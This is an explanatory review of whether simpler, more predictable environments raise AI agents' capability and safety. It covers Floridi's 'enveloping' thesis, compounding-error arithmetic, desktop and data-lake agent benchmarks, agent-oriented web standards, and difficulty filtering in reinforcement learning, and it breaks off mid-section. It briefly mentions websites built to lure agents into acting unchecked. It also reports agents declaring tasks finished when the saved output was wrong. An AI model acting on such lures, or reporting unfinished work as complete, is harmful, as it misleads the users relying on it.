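# Do easier operating environments for AI systems speed up both safety and capability progress?

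## What is an easier environment, and what is claimed for it?

The results that an artificial intelligence (AI) system achieves depend partly on its ability and partly on the setting it works in, so people can improve the results by changing either. The usual example of changing the setting is a dishwasher. It cannot tell a plate from a saucepan, but it cleans dishes well because its makers enclosed a simple spraying mechanism in a sealed box, with racks that hold everything within reach of the water. A humanoid robot at the kitchen sink would have a far harder job. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, imagines such a robot scrubbing a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush, or mistaking a tablet computer for a plate, in a room that it shares with people. The sealed box rules out these mistakes, so the dishwasher does not need to tell objects apart. A person still has to gather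 the dishes, scrape them and load the racks.

The claim about AI, which generalises from cases like these, is that AI systems will become both safer and more capable sooner if people make the systems' environments simpler, more predictable or more forgiving. The claim has no single founding text. Philosophers, machine-learning researchers, software engineers and developers of driverless cars have each argued for part of it.

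### Agents and their environments

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a standard AI textbook, define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) reduces this to two elements, the environment an agent operates in and the set of actions it can take there. More narrowly, an AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and observes the result of each.

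An AI system's environment is everything outside the system that it observes and acts on, including software, data, tools, people and physical surroundings. *Fetch.ai* (2025), a company's paper on multi-agent systems, gives a computer game as an example of a virtual environment, an operating system as a software one, and a warehouse or a soccer pitch as physical ones. The interface is the set of observations and actions through which the system deals with its environment. A system that books a flight may look at the airline's web page and move a mouse, as a person would, or send commands directly to the airline's booking software. Only the interface differs between these two cases, since the airline and the seats are the same.

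An AI system usually passes through several environments. It learns in a training environment, its developers assess it before release in a test environment, and it does real work in an operating environment. For example, if an agent will handle refunds for a shop, its developers might train it on invented customers, test it on last year's complaints, and then connect it to real customers and real money. They might train it by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. A checker, which may be a program, another model or a person, sets the reward by deciding whether each attempt succeeded.

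Any one of these environments can be easy while the others are hard. If the invented customers are all polite and the real ones are not, the agent faces a distribution shift, a difference between the situations it was trained or tested in and those it meets later. The hardest operating environment is general use, where nobody has simplified or selected the settings for the system.

### Five kinds of ease

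An environment can become easier in at least five ways.

| Kind of ease | Everyday example | Software example |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer kinds of situation | A robot vacuum cleaner works on one floor of a flat and never meets a street | A Go-playing program receives only positions from the game of Go |
| More reliable responses | A new lock opens at every turn of the key, where a worn one sticks | A frozen copy of a shopping site returns the same page to the same request |
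| A clearer interface | Barcodes let a till identify groceries without examining their shape | An agent orders goods through documented commands instead of searching a web page for the right button |
| Clearer feedback | A kitchen scale shows at once whether the bowl holds enough flour | Automatic tests show whether a new program gives the expected answers |
| Limited and reversible consequences | A learner driver practises in an empty car park | An agent edits a copy of some files, and its user can discard the copy |

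An environment that limits the harm from mistakes does not always make the task easier. A sandbox, a closed-off computing space that restricts what an agent's actions can reach, limits that harm, but the task inside it may be as hard as ever. Robbins gives a physical example, a machine with spinning blades and swinging hammers that would be acceptable only inside the protected arena of a televised robot fight. The arena protects the audience but does not help the machine win. Robbins also observes that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can only produce legal Go moves, so it would stay harmless even if somebody fed it live security-camera footage from all over the world. It would presumably play worse Go with that footage, but restricting its inputs is not what makes it harmless.

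Making an environment easier in one way can also make it harder in another. Direct commands to a bank's software give an agent a clearer interface than a web page full of menus, but they also let it send money to the wrong account in a single step. Feedback can also be clear but wrong, as when a program passes every automatic test but fails on a case the tests left out.

### Four claims in one

Capability is how often a system succeeds at what someone asks it to do, and across how wide a range of tasks. Safety is how rarely and how mildly it causes harm or acts against what its developers and users intend. An easier environment may improve only one part of either definition, so the claim that it "improves capability" or "improves safety" is ambiguous. For example, confining a robot vacuum cleaner to one floor raises its success rate but narrows its range of tasks. Similarly, a sandbox reduces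 the harm an agent does without making it less inclined to act against its user's wishes.

The general claim also combines four assertions that can be judged separately: (1) easier environments increase capability; (2) they increase safety; (3) these gains carry over to general use; and (4) speeding up both is good on balance.

The claim that easier environments raise capability is close to a truism if it means only that systems succeed more often at easier tasks. It is substantial if it means that a better interface helps systems complete the same task, with the same goal, more often, or that a system that learned in an easy environment ends up more capable than one that learned in a hard one. It doesn't follow that easier environments also raise safety. As the bank example suggests, an agent that succeeds more often can also do damage more efficiently.

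Whether the gains carry over to other settings is a separate question. An AI system that learns, unlike a dishwasher, might keep some of what it gained when it leaves the simplified setting, and how much it keeps is an empirical question. The claim that speeding up both safety and capability is good on balance is partly a value judgement. Someone could accept all the other claims and still reject this one because they think capability will outrun safety, or that people will have to adapt themselves too much to machines.

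### Simon's ant

The idea that the setting explains much of a system's behaviour predates today's AI systems. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic version in the chapter *The Psychology of Thinking* of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). He describes an ant crossing a beach on its way home. It climbs a small dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Drawn on paper, its path is irregular and hard to describe, and a viewer who did not know its origin might take it for the track of a skier or of a boat sailing upwind. Yet the ant knows only roughly where home is and deals with each obstacle as it comes. Simon concludes that the complexity of the path is in the surface of the beach. A machine of the ant's size with a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle, would probably leave a similar track.

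Simon called this an empirical hypothesis and then extended it to human beings, with two qualifications. He restricted it to thinking, excluding the rest of the body, and he counted a person's memory as part of the environment the person adapts to. The second qualification concedes a lot, because if everything a person has learned belongs to the "beach", what remains of the person is bound to look simple. Joseph Weizenbaum (1975), also a computer scientist, attacked the passage as a case of science knowingly distorting reality and then accepting the distortion as a complete account. The charge seems a little harsh, since Simon proposed a test of the hypothesis, but it does apply to anyone who treats the hypothesis as settled.

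Simon's argument can be reversed to give an engineering lesson. On a smooth beach, the same simple ant would walk almost straight home and arrive sooner, with no improvement in its abilities. Simon himself was explaining behaviour and did not recommend changing the environment.

### Floridi's "enveloping"

In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011) argued that people had for decades been "enveloping the world", that is, rebuilding ordinary surroundings so that machines of limited ability could work in them. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Manufacturers used to build envelopes one at a time, around a washing machine or within the walls of a factory. Floridi distinguished AI that reproduces the results of intelligent behaviour, which had succeeded, from AI that would produce intelligence itself, which he thought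 had got nowhere. He attributed any improvement in driverless vehicles to surroundings that had come to suit them.

*Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (Floridi, 2016) supports the thesis with the example of industrial robots. Carmakers build artificial surroundings in which the robots are sure to succeed, rather than releasing them into the world to build cars. *Enveloping the World*, Floridi's abstract for a talk, gives the example of financial markets, where nearly all the relevant data are machine-readable and programs can act on them in fractions of a second. *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (Floridi, 2020) describes a general adaptation of the environment to AI, rather than of AI to the environment, which also translates "difficult" problems into "complex" ones. In Floridi's terms, a difficult problem demands skill, as tying a shoelace does,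 while a complex one demands many steps of computation, which computers handle well.

His 2023 book on the ethics of AI adds an argument about rules, which Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* and the essays that follow it discuss at length. The rules of chess are constitutive, meaning that they define every possible move, whereas the rules of football only forbid certain things that players might do anyway. Where people can turn an activity into something like chess, an AI system can generate unlimited training data by playing against itself. This extends the thesis from operating environments to training.

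The examples are good, but they mostly show that enveloping is sufficient for success. The stronger claim, that enveloping accounts for nearly all of AI's success, has been harder to defend since large language models arrived, because these systems accept ordinary prose, photographs and speech that nobody arranged for them. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, grants that their abilities are extraordinary and attributes them to data, computing power and better algorithms rather than understanding; the essay does not mention enveloping. A defender of the thesis could reply that decades of digitising human writing were themselves a kind of enveloping. This reply has some merit, but it carries the same risk as Simon's treatment of memory, because a thesis that counts every source of success as part of the environment can no longer be wrong. Floridi's own examples reflect some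 of the change in AI since 2016. In his article that year, he remarked that his robot vacuum cleaner would never book a holiday with his credit card; nine years later, a paper of which he was the lead author described a software agent that searches for flights and hotels and attempts to book them.

*Agentic AI Optimisation (AAIO)* (Floridi, Buttaboni and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest restatement of the thesis for present-day agents. It proposes that website owners rebuild their sites for AI agents, much as they already adjust them for search engines. A raw web page can contain thousands of elements, too many for the language models of 2023 to process directly. The remedies include LLMs.txt, a plain file in which a site's owner sets out its content for language models, and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that models use to find and call outside tools. Floridi and colleagues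 expect a virtuous circle, in which more agents give owners more reason to adapt their sites, and better sites make the agents more useful.

They do not expect safety to follow by itself. Site owners could design their pages to lure agents, as they now do to deceive search engines, and the agents might act on those pages before anyone had looked at them. They warn that improving what agents can do without building the means to govern them may make existing problems worse. The earlier writings contain a different worry, that people may be forced to adjust to the technology. In an interview on the Pope's encyclical on AI, Avvenire's *No a una società che ottimizza tutto* (2026), Floridi says that AI redesigns the environment in which people act and that this environment then influences them, possibly eroding judgement and responsibility. His premise has not changed. He told Fanpage.it, in *L’enciclica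 del Papa sull’IA, l’analisi di Floridi* (2026), that AI is a new way of acting without intelligence.

Floridi presents enveloping as a condition for AI to succeed, and Robbins makes it a condition for AI to be acceptable. Robbins argues that society may use an AI system whose inner workings nobody can explain, provided that people know its training data, possible inputs and outputs, function and boundaries, and can confine it accordingly. If the envelope is too hard to build, Robbins says, nobody should use the machine. Robbins put driverless cars in that class, though driverless services in restricted areas have since tested that judgment. Robbins also concedes that a well-enveloped machine may be "spectacularly bad" at its job, so safety can rise with no gain in capability. The requirement would exclude general-purpose AI. In 2019 Robbins dismissed such AI as a distraction that was not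 even on the horizon, but that answer is much harder to defend now that general-purpose language models are in everyday use.

Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, goes furthest towards saying what a closed setting buys and what is lost on leaving it. For an AI system M, he defines certainty, C(M), as one minus the system's probability of error on its worst possible input. Scope, S(M), is the combined Kolmogorov complexity of the system's inputs and outputs, where the Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest program that generates it. The conjecture is that for every sufficiently expressive system

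C(M) × S(M) ≤ k,

where k is a fixed constant. A pocket calculator can be perfectly reliable because its scope is tiny, whereas a system that accepts any text or image must sometimes err, whatever its training. The measure of scope is an awkward one. The set of all texts below a certain length is enormous, yet a very short program generates it, so by this definition a language model's range of inputs could count as narrow. Floridi presents the inequality as unproved and suspects that it will turn out to be an empirical regularity and not a theorem.

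Even if the conjecture holds only roughly, it would count against part of the general claim, because a guarantee of correct behaviour that engineers obtain in a tightly bounded setting would no longer hold once the system moved into general use. The system could still become more reliable on average, since the conjecture concerns only the worst case. Floridi suggests building the bounded setting into the machine itself. For example, a car might combine a braking controller that engineers have formally verified under stated conditions with a neural network that interprets the camera images and will sometimes be wrong.

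## Why do AI agents achieve more in easier operating environments?

Floridi's conjecture concerns the worst input a system could receive. In ordinary work, an agent is more likely to fail because something small goes wrong at one of the many steps in its task. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) argues from this observation that the environments in which agents work should be redesigned.

### Small errors over many steps

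Ding and Wang's example is an agent that buys goods for a company. It finds suppliers, compares their specifications and prices, asks about customisation, negotiates terms, pays, and checks that the goods have arrived. Any of these steps can fail through no fault of the agent. The search engine may list stock that has run out, for instance, or the pricing service may respond so slowly that the agent gives up. Let δ be the probability that the environment responds correctly at any one step. If the steps succeed or fail independently, and the agent has one attempt at each, it completes a task of k steps with probability

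P = δ^k.

The six-step purchase has a 74% chance of success when δ is 0.95, 53% when it is 0.9, and 26% when it is 0.8. Longer tasks are less likely to succeed, and with δ at 0.9, an agent would complete a 20-step task about 12% of the time.

Ding and Wang call δ "determinism quality", which is a little misleading because it measures whether responses are correct, not whether they are repeatable. A shop that quoted the same wrong price every day would be perfectly repeatable but have a δ of zero. Measuring δ therefore requires comparing responses with the actual stock, price or delivery, not just sending the same request twice.

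The argument so far is arithmetic, and the figures of 74%, 53% and 26% are predictions for a test that Ding and Wang have proposed but not run. The test would use τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks for a simulated retailer, and would replace a chosen share of the retailer's correct responses with plausible wrong ones. Ding and Wang both work for Alibaba, which runs commerce platforms, and they conclude that commercial supply platforms are among the best environments available for advancing AI. They describe their position as independent of any platform. Their employer doesn't affect whether the formula is right, but it is a reason to look closely at what they infer from it.

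### Does the arithmetic favour changing the environment?

Ding and Wang infer that investment in the environment has "exponential" returns, whereas making models more robust brings "at best linear improvements". The formula does not support this contrast, because it leaves out the agent's own mistakes. Suppose that the agent, having received a correct response, acts on it correctly with probability m. The probability of finishing the task is then

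P = (δm)^k.

Raising either factor by 5% of its value multiplies the chance of completing six steps by 1.05^6, or about 1.34. For equal gains in percentage points, raising the lower factor helps more. With δ at 0.95 and m at 0.8, for example, the agent completes six steps 19% of the time. A perfect environment (δ = 1) would raise this to 26%, while raising the agent's reliability, m, by the same five points would raise it to 28%.

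An environment can also change k, the number of steps. If the supplier's platform combined all six steps into one operation that worked nine times out of ten, the agent would succeed 90% of the time instead of 53%. Ding and Wang's formula treats k as given, but in the experiments described below, the number of steps often changes with the interface.

Retries weaken the argument further. If an agent can try each step up to r times, and its attempts are independent, the per-step success rate rises to 1 − (1 − δ)^r. One retry per step raises a per-step success rate of 0.9 to 0.99, and six-step success from 53% to 94%. Ding and Wang argue that time, cost and request limits keep retries scarce, so each step of a long task gets fewer. But their calculation divides the retries evenly among the steps, which an agent has no reason to do. With only two retries for the whole purchase, used wherever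 a step fails, it would succeed 96% of the time.

All this assumes that the agent notices the failure and can undo it. An agent that pays a supplier, receives no confirmation and pays again may have bought the goods twice. Clear feedback and reversible consequences can therefore help more than a lower error rate. If each attempt at a step works 80% of the time and the agent can safely retry once per step, it completes a six-step task 78% of the time, compared with 74% if each attempt works 95% of the time but the agent can't retry.

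The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but in practice they often cluster. Suppose a booking service works perfectly in 90% of sessions and is down in the rest. The average per-step success rate is still 0.9, but the agent completes its task 90% of the time whether the task has six steps or sixty. But retrying within a bad session achieves nothing, so clustering makes long tasks more feasible and retries less useful.

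Ding and Wang accept that clustering changes the numbers, but they go too far in claiming that success still falls exponentially with the number of steps unless some share of sessions is perfect. If the per-step success rate δ varies evenly between 0 and 1 from one session to the next, a perfect session has probability zero, yet average success over k steps is 1/(k + 1). For six steps that is 14%, against less than 2% if every step independently had the same average rate of 0.5. They are still right that small per-step improvements can matter a great deal in long tasks when errors are independent and the agent cannot correct them, but this gives no general reason to prefer improving the environment to improving the agent.

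### The same tasks in newer software

To measure the environment's effect, an experimenter has to change it while keeping the agent and the task the same. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) does this by using existing releases of the same software as the different environments. Its benchmark, DeskIF-Bench, has 255 tasks in six desktop programs, including the mapping program QGIS, the 3D graphics program Blender and the presentation program Impress. Agents were tested on four releases of each program, spanning several years. They controlled the programs by writing code for the programming interface instead of looking at the screen and clicking. An automatic checker then inspected the saved file.

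The two models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both scored higher with the newest release than with the oldest in all six programs. The largest gains were in QGIS, where success rose from 33% to 65% with Haiku and from 41% to 69% with DeepSeek. In Impress, it rose from 33% to 52% with Haiku and from 40% to 58% with DeepSeek. The scoring was lenient because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts passed, while a person who delegates a task usually wants the first attempt to work.

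For example, an agent working in QGIS had to colour a world map by each country's GDP, using intervals of equal width. In the old release, it had to work out eleven intervals and assemble the colour scheme through a long series of poorly documented commands, and it failed after 33 turns. The new release has a single operation that creates all the intervals from a given width. With it, the same agent finished in 11 turns and read about a twentieth as much text.

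A new release differs from an old one in more than its interface. It may contain fewer faults, and a model may know some releases better than others from its training data. Wu and colleagues excluded tasks whose result an older release could not produce, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation but not these two. Their finding is still striking because the developers designed these releases for human users, not AI agents.

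Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to two properties of the interface. The first is discoverability, or how easily an agent can find out what operations exist and how to use them. For instance, the average function description in QGIS grew by 20% between the oldest and newest releases. The second is granularity, or how closely the available operations match what users want to do. QGIS's toolbox of ready-made operations grew from 272 to 440 over the same releases, so the easier environment had more options.

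The evidence for these explanations is less consistent than the success rates. In QGIS tasks that the models solved with every release, Haiku's average fell from 30.4 operations per task to 21.2, as we would expect if the operations matched the goals better. DeepSeek used slightly more operations, although its success rate had risen by 28 points. It spent about 30% fewer turns exploring the interface, whereas Haiku's exploration hardly changed. The new release may have helped the two models in different ways, or some third factor may have helped them both.

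The third property, observability, hardly improved in any of the programs. An interface is observable if the agent can inspect the result of a change as directly as it made the change. In QGIS, one command rotates the pattern that fills an area on a map, but no matching command reports the angle. Wu and colleagues found 581 attempts in which the agent announced that it had finished but the saved file was wrong. The agents had run some kind of check in 569 of these, and in 416 they had independently read back the result. These findings count against the retry formula, which assumes that an agent knows when a step has failed. They also suggest that showing agents the result is not enough, because agents can look at a wrong answer and accept it.

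### Interfaces built for agents

Agents can benefit from interfaces designed for them as well as from ordinary software development. Wu and colleagues built a system called ANIS that explores an installed program and generates a set of commands for agents. Where it can, it pairs commands that change something with commands that read it back. On an enlarged set of 368 tasks in eight programs, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 68.5% through the program's own programming interface to 74.5% through ANIS, and Haiku's rose from 61.4% to 67.4%. These six-point gains are much smaller than the gain between the oldest and newest QGIS releases. Agents using ANIS also processed about three-quarters fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per task.

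A simpler interface helps an agent only if the agent can still do the task with it. Despite the average gain, DeepSeek's success rate with ANIS fell from 97% to 77% in FreeCAD, a program for designing mechanical parts, and fell slightly in Blender. ANIS keeps a command only if it works when tried, but many operations in these two programs work only after the user has set up or selected the right objects, so ANIS left out some useful commands. A rival system, CLI-Anything, did far worse for a similar reason: it generated a neat set of commands that left out much of what the programs could do, and DeepSeek solved only 17% of the tasks with it.

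The commands for reading back results mattered a good deal. When Wu and colleagues told DeepSeek not to use them, success with the basic ANIS commands fell from 72% to 60%. It fell by 30 points in the spreadsheet program Calc but didn't fall in three of the other programs. One agent without these commands had to turn a chair to face a table in a Blender scene. It rotated the chair by 180 degrees and received a message that the command had succeeded, but the chair ended up facing the wrong way because the agent had never found out which way it faced at the start.

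A much larger gain came from a system that spares agents from clicking through menus. Wang, Li and Chen (2026), in *From Imperative to Declarative*, note that making every slide in a PowerPoint presentation blue takes six clicks, most of which only bring the right button into view. Their system maps a program's menus in advance. The agent then names the controls it wants, here "Blue" and "Apply to All", and ordinary software does the clicking. The agent can also ask for a scrollbar to move to 80% instead of dragging it and checking the screen to see where it stopped.

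Wang and colleagues tested this on 27 tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, running each task three times. GPT-5 succeeded in 44.4% of attempts with the usual screen interface and 74.1% with the new one, or 1.67 times as many. In more than 61% of the successful attempts, the agent handled the user's whole request in a single call to the model. The smaller GPT-5-mini improved from 17.3% to 43.2%, almost matching GPT-5 with the usual interface. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were so few tasks, but success rates improved in every configuration they tested.

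Telling an agent how to use an awkward interface seems to help much less than giving it a better one, at least for models of this generation. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the map of the menus but made it click as before, and its success rate was 42.0%, no better than without the map. The map alone therefore does not seem to explain the agent's improvement. Wu and colleagues found much the same when they gave four models the official manuals for the desktop programs. One model improved by 1.4 points and the other three got slightly worse.

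Of the 45 failed attempts through the ordinary screen, 21 came from trouble finding or operating controls. The new interface reduced total failures to 21, about four in five of which came from misunderstanding the task or what a control does. In terms of the formula, the interface removed steps and made the remaining ones more reliable, but it could not clarify what the user meant.

Different baselines probably explain much of why this interface added 30 points and ANIS only six. Wang and colleagues compared their interface with pointing and clicking on a screen. They left out Office's own programming interface because many programs have nothing like it. Wu and colleagues started from a programming interface, so their agent already didn't need to use the screen. The two results are consistent if most of the benefit comes from no longer using a display designed for people, and further refinements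 add less. Whether either benefit will last as models get better at using screens is a separate question.

Both systems take some work to set up. ANIS needs between 17 and 36 hours of automatic processing for each program. The Office interface needs under three hours of automatic mapping and about a day and a half of human work, and the map is valid for only one version of the program. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the interface cannot help with freehand drawing, and that web pages change too often to be mapped in advance this way.

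These experiments do not test Ding and Wang's δ. A desktop program nearly always does what its commands specify, so its responses are already about as reliable as they could be. The new interfaces reduced the number of steps, k, and raised m, the probability that the agent acts correctly at each one. Because the same agent makes fewer mistakes with better tools, m depends on the interface as well as the agent. There is less direct evidence for the effect of reliable responses, which is central to Ding and Wang's case, than for the effect of a clear interface.

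### Finding the right data

An agent with perfect tools will still fail if it cannot find the information it needs. *LakeQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,007 questions about a collection of roughly 40 million files from Wikipedia and the US government's open-data site. One question is which elementary school had the fewest violent incidents, among those with an average class size of at most ten in the neighbourhoods bordering Clinton Hill, Brooklyn. The agent has to identify the neighbourhoods, find lists of schools, look up class sizes over several years and then consult the incident records. It needs the earlier answers before it can search sensibly for the later files.

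The best model on the full set, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 33% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.2 answered 18%. Stronger models have since replaced both, so the reasons for failure will stay useful longer than the scores. Accuracy was lower on questions that required more documents, as expected from the compounding argument, but those questions may also be harder in other ways.

LakeQA reports that agents failed mainly because they did not find or open the right files. A breakdown of 135 questions supports this for two of the three models examined. GPT-5-mini failed on 132 questions, and in 112 of those its searches returned none of the required datasets. GPT-5.2 failed on 111. In 31 of those its searches also returned none of the required datasets, and in another 56 they returned at least one but the model did not open any.

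Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, had opened or analysed a required file in 49 of its 90 failures and still gave the wrong answer. These failures could reflect either poor reasoning or missing information, because the agent might have had one of the necessary files and lacked the others. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that overlaps with the LakeQA team, argues that agents' failures are increasingly due to missing information rather than poor reasoning. The breakdown of failures supports this claim for the weaker models but doesn't settle it for the strongest.

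Wijaya, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the causes more cleanly in a follow-up experiment, reported in *SANA*. They gave agents near-ideal versions of all their tools, then put back ordinary versions, one at a time or all together. The ideal search tool returned only files that the question required. The ideal plan listed the intermediate questions in the right order. The ideal analysis tool supplied the verified answer whenever the agent asked the right question about the right file, and otherwise a stronger model wrote the necessary code. They tested agents on the 135 LakeQA questions and on 83 questions from KramaBench, a benchmark with a far smaller collection of files.

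| Questions | Model | Correct with basic tools | Correct with near-ideal tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| LakeQA (about 40 million files) | GPT-5.4 nano | 20.7% | 37.0% |
| LakeQA (about 40 million files) | GPT-5-mini | 56.3% | 76.3% |
| KramaBench (1,764 files) | GPT-5.4 nano | 44.6% | 87.9% |
| KramaBench (1,764 files) | GPT-5-mini | 62.6% | 90.4% |

With the other tools near-ideal, replacing basic keyword search with ideal search added 13 or 14 points on LakeQA, depending on the model. It added only 2 to 6 points on KramaBench, presumably because there is less to search through. Ideal analysis helped on both, adding 8 to 24 points. The ideal plan helped LakeQA accuracy less than ideal search or ideal analysis did. The agents could usually write a reasonable plan themselves, but they often did not follow either that plan or the ideal one.

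Ding and Wang's question about whether to invest in models or environments has a different answer on each benchmark in the table. On LakeQA, the stronger model with basic tools scored 56%, well above the weaker model's 37% with near-ideal tools. On KramaBench, the weaker model with near-ideal tools did better, scoring 88% against 63% for the stronger model with basic tools.

The near-ideal tools also couldn't be used in practice, because their designers knew the answers in advance. One of them contained a more capable model, so part of the gain came from a better AI system rather than an easier environment. Wijaya and colleagues also tried improvements that are available in practice, such as a search method that goes beyond matching keywords. Together, these raised one model's score on LakeQA by 1.5 points and lowered the other's by 1.5. On KramaBench, they raised the two models' scores by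 4 and 13 points.

GPT-5-mini answered 3 of the 135 LakeQA questions correctly in the original study and 56% of them with the basic tools in the follow-up. For the follow-up, Wijaya and colleagues had added file descriptions and previews to the search results, a method for condensing long records of earlier work, and a prompt telling the agent to reconsider when it was repeating itself. This comparison wasn't designed as an experiment, the effects of the individual changes can't be separated, and Wijaya and colleagues warn against treating their results as a repeat of the original study. Still, such a large improvement with the same model suggests that GPT-5-mini's original score reflected its operating environment at least as much as its ability.

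Preparing data in advance can also save money without making an agent more accurate. Ang and colleagues built a system that turns a long series of conversations between two people into database tables of events, interests and relationships. An agent that consulted the tables answered questions about as accurately as a leading model that was given the full conversations, but read only about a tenth as much text.

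### Websites for agents

These findings apply most obviously to the web, where most pages are designed for human readers. In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) proposed that researchers and developers create "agentic web interfaces" designed for agents from the start. They argue that agents have three ways to use a website, all of them poor. A screenshot leaves out whatever is inside a closed menu. The code behind the page is complete but can exceed a million tokens, so at $2 per million tokens a 20-step task could cost about $40. The site's programming interface is compact but usually offers fewer actions than the page.

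Their proposal lists six principles. The interfaces should follow a common standard, keep people in control, protect users and sites from harm, give agents only the information they need, run efficiently, and suit the developers who maintain them. For example, an agent might sort a list of products with the same command on every shopping site, need the user's permission to delete an account, and wait in a queue when too many other agents are using the site. Lù and colleagues deliberately offered no prototype because they thought the design should be a joint effort.

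The paper distinguishes its idea from the existing Model Context Protocol, which standardises how messages travel between models and tools but leaves each service to define its own commands. Two sites that store code may therefore require different information for the same request. The protocol also does not keep track of where the agent is in a task. After asking for a list of white shoes, an agent that wanted them sorted by price would have to request the whole list again.

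Within months, Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2025) presented a working version in *Building the Web for Agents*. They created two new elements for web pages. One describes an action the agent may take, such as adding an item to a task list, and the other supplies information it may need, such as what is already on the list. A browser extension collects these descriptions and passes them to the user's chosen model. The website has no access to the user's conversation with the model, and the model receives only what the site chooses to share. Sixteen developers tried the system at a three-day hackathon and built a variety of working applications. This shows that developers can learn the system quickly, which matters for adoption, but a hackathon cannot show how much more reliably agents would complete people's tasks.

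*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) surveys the standards that the largest AI and software companies had published by mid-2026. Besides Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, they include Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, through which agents communicate with each other, and Microsoft's NLWeb, which lets a website take questions in ordinary language and also makes it available through Anthropic's protocol. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops standards for the web, has a community group on the subject. The industry has therefore adopted much of the general idea, but through overlapping protocols rather than the single interface that Lù and colleagues had in mind. Websites are also free to ignore a published standard, so its existence doesn't show how many have been rebuilt to suit agents.

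Parts of the web have instead become harder for AI systems to access. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries over 16% of global internet traffic, began to block AI crawlers unless a site's owner allows them, and introduced a way to charge them for access. Crawlers collect pages in bulk for AI companies, whereas an agent might visit a site to book one person's flight, but sites can find it hard to tell one kind of automated visitor from another. Sites that depend on advertising also gain little from making themselves convenient for visitors that never look at the ads. Bandara and colleagues cite Cloudflare's figure that, by mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler was fetching 73,000 pages for every human visitor it sent back.

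Shops have a clearer motive to serve agents, since an agent can buy things. But a common protocol only standardises how an agent places an order, and the listed stock or price can still be wrong. The interface experiments do not test this part of Ding and Wang's argument. Better service for agents could also hurt some sellers. Many platforms shuffle their search results a little, which gives new sellers a chance to be seen, and Ding and Wang admit that the stable rankings they recommend would favour established ones. They leave this problem to later work. They do suggest that platforms give stable results only to agents and keep shuffling them for people, but this is meant to protect human shoppers, and agents would still find new sellers less easily.

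## Do easier training environments make AI systems learn faster?

A better interface helps an agent only while the agent is using it. An easier training environment could have a more lasting effect, because reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself, and the model keeps that adjustment in other environments. But making the training tasks as easy as possible does not work, because a system learns nothing from tasks that it always solves or always fails.

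### Tasks that teach nothing

Suppose a task consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, only one sequence of choices is right, and the checker rewards only the complete sequence. A learner that guesses at random will find it about once in a million tries (2^20 is 1,048,576). Until then every attempt earns zero, which gives no basis for favouring one attempt over another in training. Now suppose the checker rewards each block of five choices in turn, and the learner keeps each block it gets right. Each block takes 2^5 = 32 tries on average, so all four take about 128. Rewarding every single choice would reduce the total to 40.

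This saving is possible only if someone can recognize a correct first block. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review, lists three other ways to ease a task that is too hard, which researchers used before language models and have since adapted to them: ordering tasks from easy to hard, starting the learner closer to the goal, and giving frequent rewards at first and rarer ones later.

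Tasks that are too easy fail for a different reason, which is clearest in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the procedure compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, A is about +1.73 for each success and about −0.58 for each failure. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group doesn't change the model.

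With a success rate of p, the probability that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8.

| Success rate on the task | Groups of 8 with mixed results | Groups of 64 with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

Larger groups help, but here they use eight times as much computing and still make little difference at a success rate of 0.1%. It is therefore sensible to train on tasks whose difficulty matches the learner's current ability.

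Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prove that a 50% success rate is best. They measured how much a task has to teach by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's initial behaviour and the best behaviour available to it. "Best" here includes a penalty, of strength β, for straying from the initial model. For a reward of 0 or 1, the exact divergence is

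ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β.

Bae and colleagues state that this is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which peaks at p = 0.5. The formula is not a strict lower bound, because with p = 0.5 and β = 1 it gives 0.125, while the exact value is 0.120. It is a good approximation when the penalty is strong, but when the penalty is weak the exact value peaks on harder tasks, at a success rate of about 10% when β is 0.1. Under the exact expression, there is still nothing to learn at a success rate of 0% or 100%.

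### Matching difficulty to the learner

Bae and colleagues also tested the idea on a small language model learning mathematics. At every training step, their system measured the model's success rate on candidate problems and kept only the problems whose rate fell within a chosen range. The model averaged 26.3% on five mathematics tests when trained without a filter, and 30.1% when trained on problems it solved between 30% and 70% of the time. With a narrower range of 40% to 60%, the model passed the best result of unfiltered training in fewer than half as many steps, but training could take longer overall because the system had to generate and discard so many attempts.

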